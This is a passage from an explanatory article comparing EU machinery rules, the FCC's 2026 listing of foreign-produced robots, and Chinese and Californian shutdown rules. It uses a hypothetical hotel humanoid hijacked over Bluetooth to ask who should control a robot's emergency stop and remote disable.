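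Those rules mostly set goals, and technical standards turn the goals into tests. The standard for balancing robots in factories, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. If a humanoid takes three seconds to sit down, its maker can call that "as quickly as possible", and an inspector who disagrees has no agreed test to apply. The duty will still be binding in January, but until the standard is ready it will be harder to enforce against a maker that does the minimum.

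### What the FCC banned

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security, and new equipment on that list cannot get authorisation. The FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list on 28 July, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026).

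The commission acted on a determination that a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it the day before. It did not make its own assessment of the robots. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the commission can update the list only at the direction of national security authorities.

The definition, reproduced in Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, covers a machine that

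- can move or navigate on the ground,
- works at a distance from its operator by following commands or reacting to its sensors,
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station, and
- has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls such things as its movement or data collection.

The US ban leaves out road vehicles with network connections, trains, drones, underwater craft, medical devices and fixed robot arms. The FCC calls the banned category "mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds", but it also covers robot vacuums and lawnmowers, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

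A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it passes a test from the rules on government purchasing. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the maker must manufacture it in the United States, and that American components must exceed 65% of the cost of all components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If D is the cost of domestic components and F the cost of foreign ones, the robot passes when

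D / (D + F) > 0.65

Suppose a company in Ohio assembles a humanoid robot from $10,000 worth of components, $6,000 of which are American. The robot is still "foreign-produced" because its domestic share is only 60%. To change that, the company would have to move just over $500 of its spending to American suppliers, and another $1,000 by 2029. Replacing a Chinese sensor with a German one would not help, because parts from allies also count as foreign.

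The test measures cost, which has little to do with security. A $20 foreign Bluetooth module makes up 0.2% of this robot's component cost, so it would hardly affect the result even if the module let strangers take control. A separate FCC rule, in force since 13 October 2026, bars some devices that contain chips from companies named on the list, such as Huawei. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that this rule doesn't extend to foreign robot makers in general.

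The security agencies based their case partly on three published flaws, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026): the exposed home robots found in early 2026, Unitree's 2025 Bluetooth flaw and the hidden tunnel in its Go1 robot dog. The agencies warned that hostile actors could use data from robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The flaws make this fear reasonable, but people testing the robots found all three, and none is known to have involved a foreign government.

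Besides improving security, the government wants to bring manufacturing back to the United States, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. This helps explain why the rule's test is based on the cost of parts. The rule names no country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says it is widely understood to target China. Chinese companies made nearly 90% of the humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*.

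American companies disagree about the ban. Digital Trends reports that Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics welcome protection from cheaper Chinese competitors, while founders of other start-ups consider the 65% threshold nearly impossible to meet for now. Some motors and sensors are unavailable from American suppliers, and employees have reportedly brought parts from China in their luggage to keep prototypes working.

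### Exemptions, old models and repairs

A maker of foreign-produced robots can apply to the Department of War (the Pentagon) for conditional approval. Sidley reports that applications close on 1 January 2028. An applicant must disclose its ownership and suppliers, and state how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest in the United States. The department's decisions are final.

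By late October 2026 the department had approved robots from at least seven companies. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists, among others, a floor cleaner from the Californian company Matic Robots and a whole class of guided vehicles from T-Robotics of South Korea. A foreign company can still enter the market, but it has to promise to move production to the United States.

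Approval may also involve some checking of the product. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* (2026) reports that Matic must meet updated vetting requirements as well as its manufacturing commitments. The thoroughness of this vetting matters because a security test before approval might have caught a flaw like DJI's, in which a server did not check who owned a robot. Building a factory in Ohio would not fix such a flaw.

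The ban does not affect robots people already own, and importers may still import and sell any model the FCC authorised before 28 July. Unlike the EU, which exempts individual machines already on the market, the United States exempts whole models, so a foreign maker could, for example, sell another 50,000 units of an old design.

This rule also does not stop the federal government from buying the banned robots. Other legislation may limit such purchases, since the House of Representatives' defence bill targets humanoids from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

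Without an exception, Sidley writes, the US ban would have blocked even security patches for older robots. Under rules in force since December 2025, makers may not use the usual procedure for changing authorised equipment once it is on the Covered List. On the same day as the ban, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allowed software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029. If the waiver then lapsed without a replacement, makers could not legally fix newly discovered flaws in these robots.

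Hardware is harder to change, because each new unit of an old model must be identical to the one the FCC authorised. The Legal 500 reports that on 22 October Intel received the first hardware waiver for robots, which lets it modify guided vehicles in its own factories for one year. The FCC kept the nature of the changes confidential, so other companies cannot learn much from the decision.

This restriction can block the replacement for an insecure robot while the original stays on sale. Unitree says it can fix the G1's unencrypted remote only in its next generation of hardware. If the FCC had already authorised the G1, dealers could keep importing the flawed version, but Unitree would need an approval or a waiver to sell the corrected one in the US. The FCC has proposed permanent rules that would allow more changes to authorised products, and it should prioritise security repairs to hardware.

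### One hijacked humanoid under both laws

Suppose a hotel uses a Chinese-made humanoid to greet guests. A stranger in the lobby takes full control of it over Bluetooth by exploiting a flaw like the key that Unitree robots shared in 2025. The stranger turns off the robot's detection of people and makes it swing its arms at a guest. The table compares how each law would deal with this attack and with a harmful update from the robot's maker.

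| What went wrong | EU Machinery Regulation | US listing |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit has the same Bluetooth key | Very probably breaks the rules on malicious attempts and corruption | Keeps out a new foreign model, but not an old or American one |
| The intruder switches off the detection of people | The maker must protect safety software from tampering | No requirement |
| Staff cannot stop the arms | An emergency stop must work in every mode | No requirement |
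| The maker sends a harmful update | Not clearly covered | Keeps out a new foreign model, but not an American one with foreign software |

A maker that followed the rules would not sell this robot in Europe after 20 January 2027. But the maker usually decides for itself whether the robot's Bluetooth is secure. If it got this wrong, the attack would still work until someone noticed the flaw and the authorities acted. Even then, the robot would probably have an emergency stop, which staff could use against an unforeseen attack.

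The American rule would have stopped the hotel from buying a new foreign model. The manager would have bought an older foreign model, an approved one or an American one instead. Any of these could be just as easy to hijack, as the American-made Vision 60 robot dog was.

How much the ban reduces hijacks depends on what people buy instead. Suppose new foreign models would have made up 40% of sales and half of them have a serious flaw, compared with 40% of the robots that buyers choose in their place. The share of all robots sold with a serious flaw then falls by

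0.40 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

These numbers are invented. If the replacements were as badly protected as the robots they replaced, the reduction would be zero, and if they were worse protected, the ban would increase the danger. A rule requiring every robot to have its own key would help no matter which robot the buyer chose.

A ban based on origin makes more sense when the attacker is the maker, or a government that can give the maker orders. A design rule gives little protection in that case, because the robot is supposed to accept its maker's updates. The EU's requirement to withstand malicious attempts refers only to "third parties", and a maker updating its own product is not obviously one. If war broke out over Taiwan, the American government would have good reason to worry about thousands of robots that a company in Hangzhou could reprogram overnight.

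The American rule only partly addresses this worry. Sidley notes that a robot's country of design does not count in the cost test. A company could build a humanoid in Texas, mostly from American parts, and run it with software written and updated in China, and the robot would not be on the list. The Department of War asks where a robot's design and onboard software come from only when a maker applies for approval, and a company that passes the cost test does not need to apply.

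The US Commerce Department's rule for cars addresses the problem more directly. It restricts software and connection hardware linked to China or Russia, and phases the restrictions in by model year. A similar rule for robots would focus on who can send them commands, and would let American companies use Japanese motors. It would not prevent ordinary security mistakes, so it would work best alongside design rules like Europe's.

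### Shutdown rules in China and California

China has identity codes for robots. After an accident, a code could help investigators trace the robot's maker, its owner and perhaps its repairs. It cannot stop the robot, and investigators would need a record of commands to tell who was controlling it at the time.

In December 2026, a Chinese ministry proposed a one-click shutdown for a robot's emotional modes. A user could presumably press it to end a simulated friendship, but it would not stop the robot from crushing someone's hand. A companion robot can do both emotional and physical harm, so it needs a separate emergency stop for its motion.

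California's SB 1047, the best-known American state bill with a shutdown requirement, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. If a robot used such a model as its planner, shutting down the model would stop new plans from reaching the robot. Its movement controller could still carry out the last plan, so shutting down the model is a poor substitute for cutting power to the motors.

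### Who holds the remote disable

A remote disable function protects an owner only if the owner controls it. If the maker controls it, the owner has to reach the maker, at any hour, and convince it to send the command. The maker could also disable the robot against the owner's wishes, for example after a missed payment or on orders from its government.

In the determination quoted by the FCC, US agencies warned that foreign firms could turn off power inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The listing of robots mentions commandeering but sets no rule about who may disable a robot. An American maker could therefore build in a way to disable its robots remotely that only its own staff can use, and the owner of a hijacked robot would have to wait for them to act.

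The EU's supervision rules create a similar dependence. An autonomous robot that needs supervision must not run without it, which is sensible in a warehouse where the owner's staff supervise it. But the regulation defines the supervisor as the person responsible for supervision and doesn't require that person to work for the owner, so the maker could supervise the robots from its own servers. A server failure, a bankruptcy or a trade dispute could then stop every customer's robots.

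A mass shutdown of humanoid robots is also physically dangerous because they can fall on people. If a maker cut the power to 10,000 of them at once, and one in 50 had a person close enough to be hit, 200 people would be at risk. A remote disable for a humanoid therefore needs the same controlled descent as an emergency stop, and the robot must be able to complete it without a network connection.

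Makers could give owners control and still be able to respond to an attack. The robot could accept a stop command signed with either the maker's key or a key on the owner's phone, but require the owner's key to restart. The maker could then halt a hijacked fleet quickly, and a thief who stole only the maker's key could not restart the robots. The maker or the thief could still stop a robot against its owner's wishes. Requiring the owner's consent for the maker's stop commands would prevent this, but the maker could not then help an owner who was asleep during an attack.

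Neither key would stop an intruder who had full control of the robot's main computer, so the owner would still need an emergency stop.
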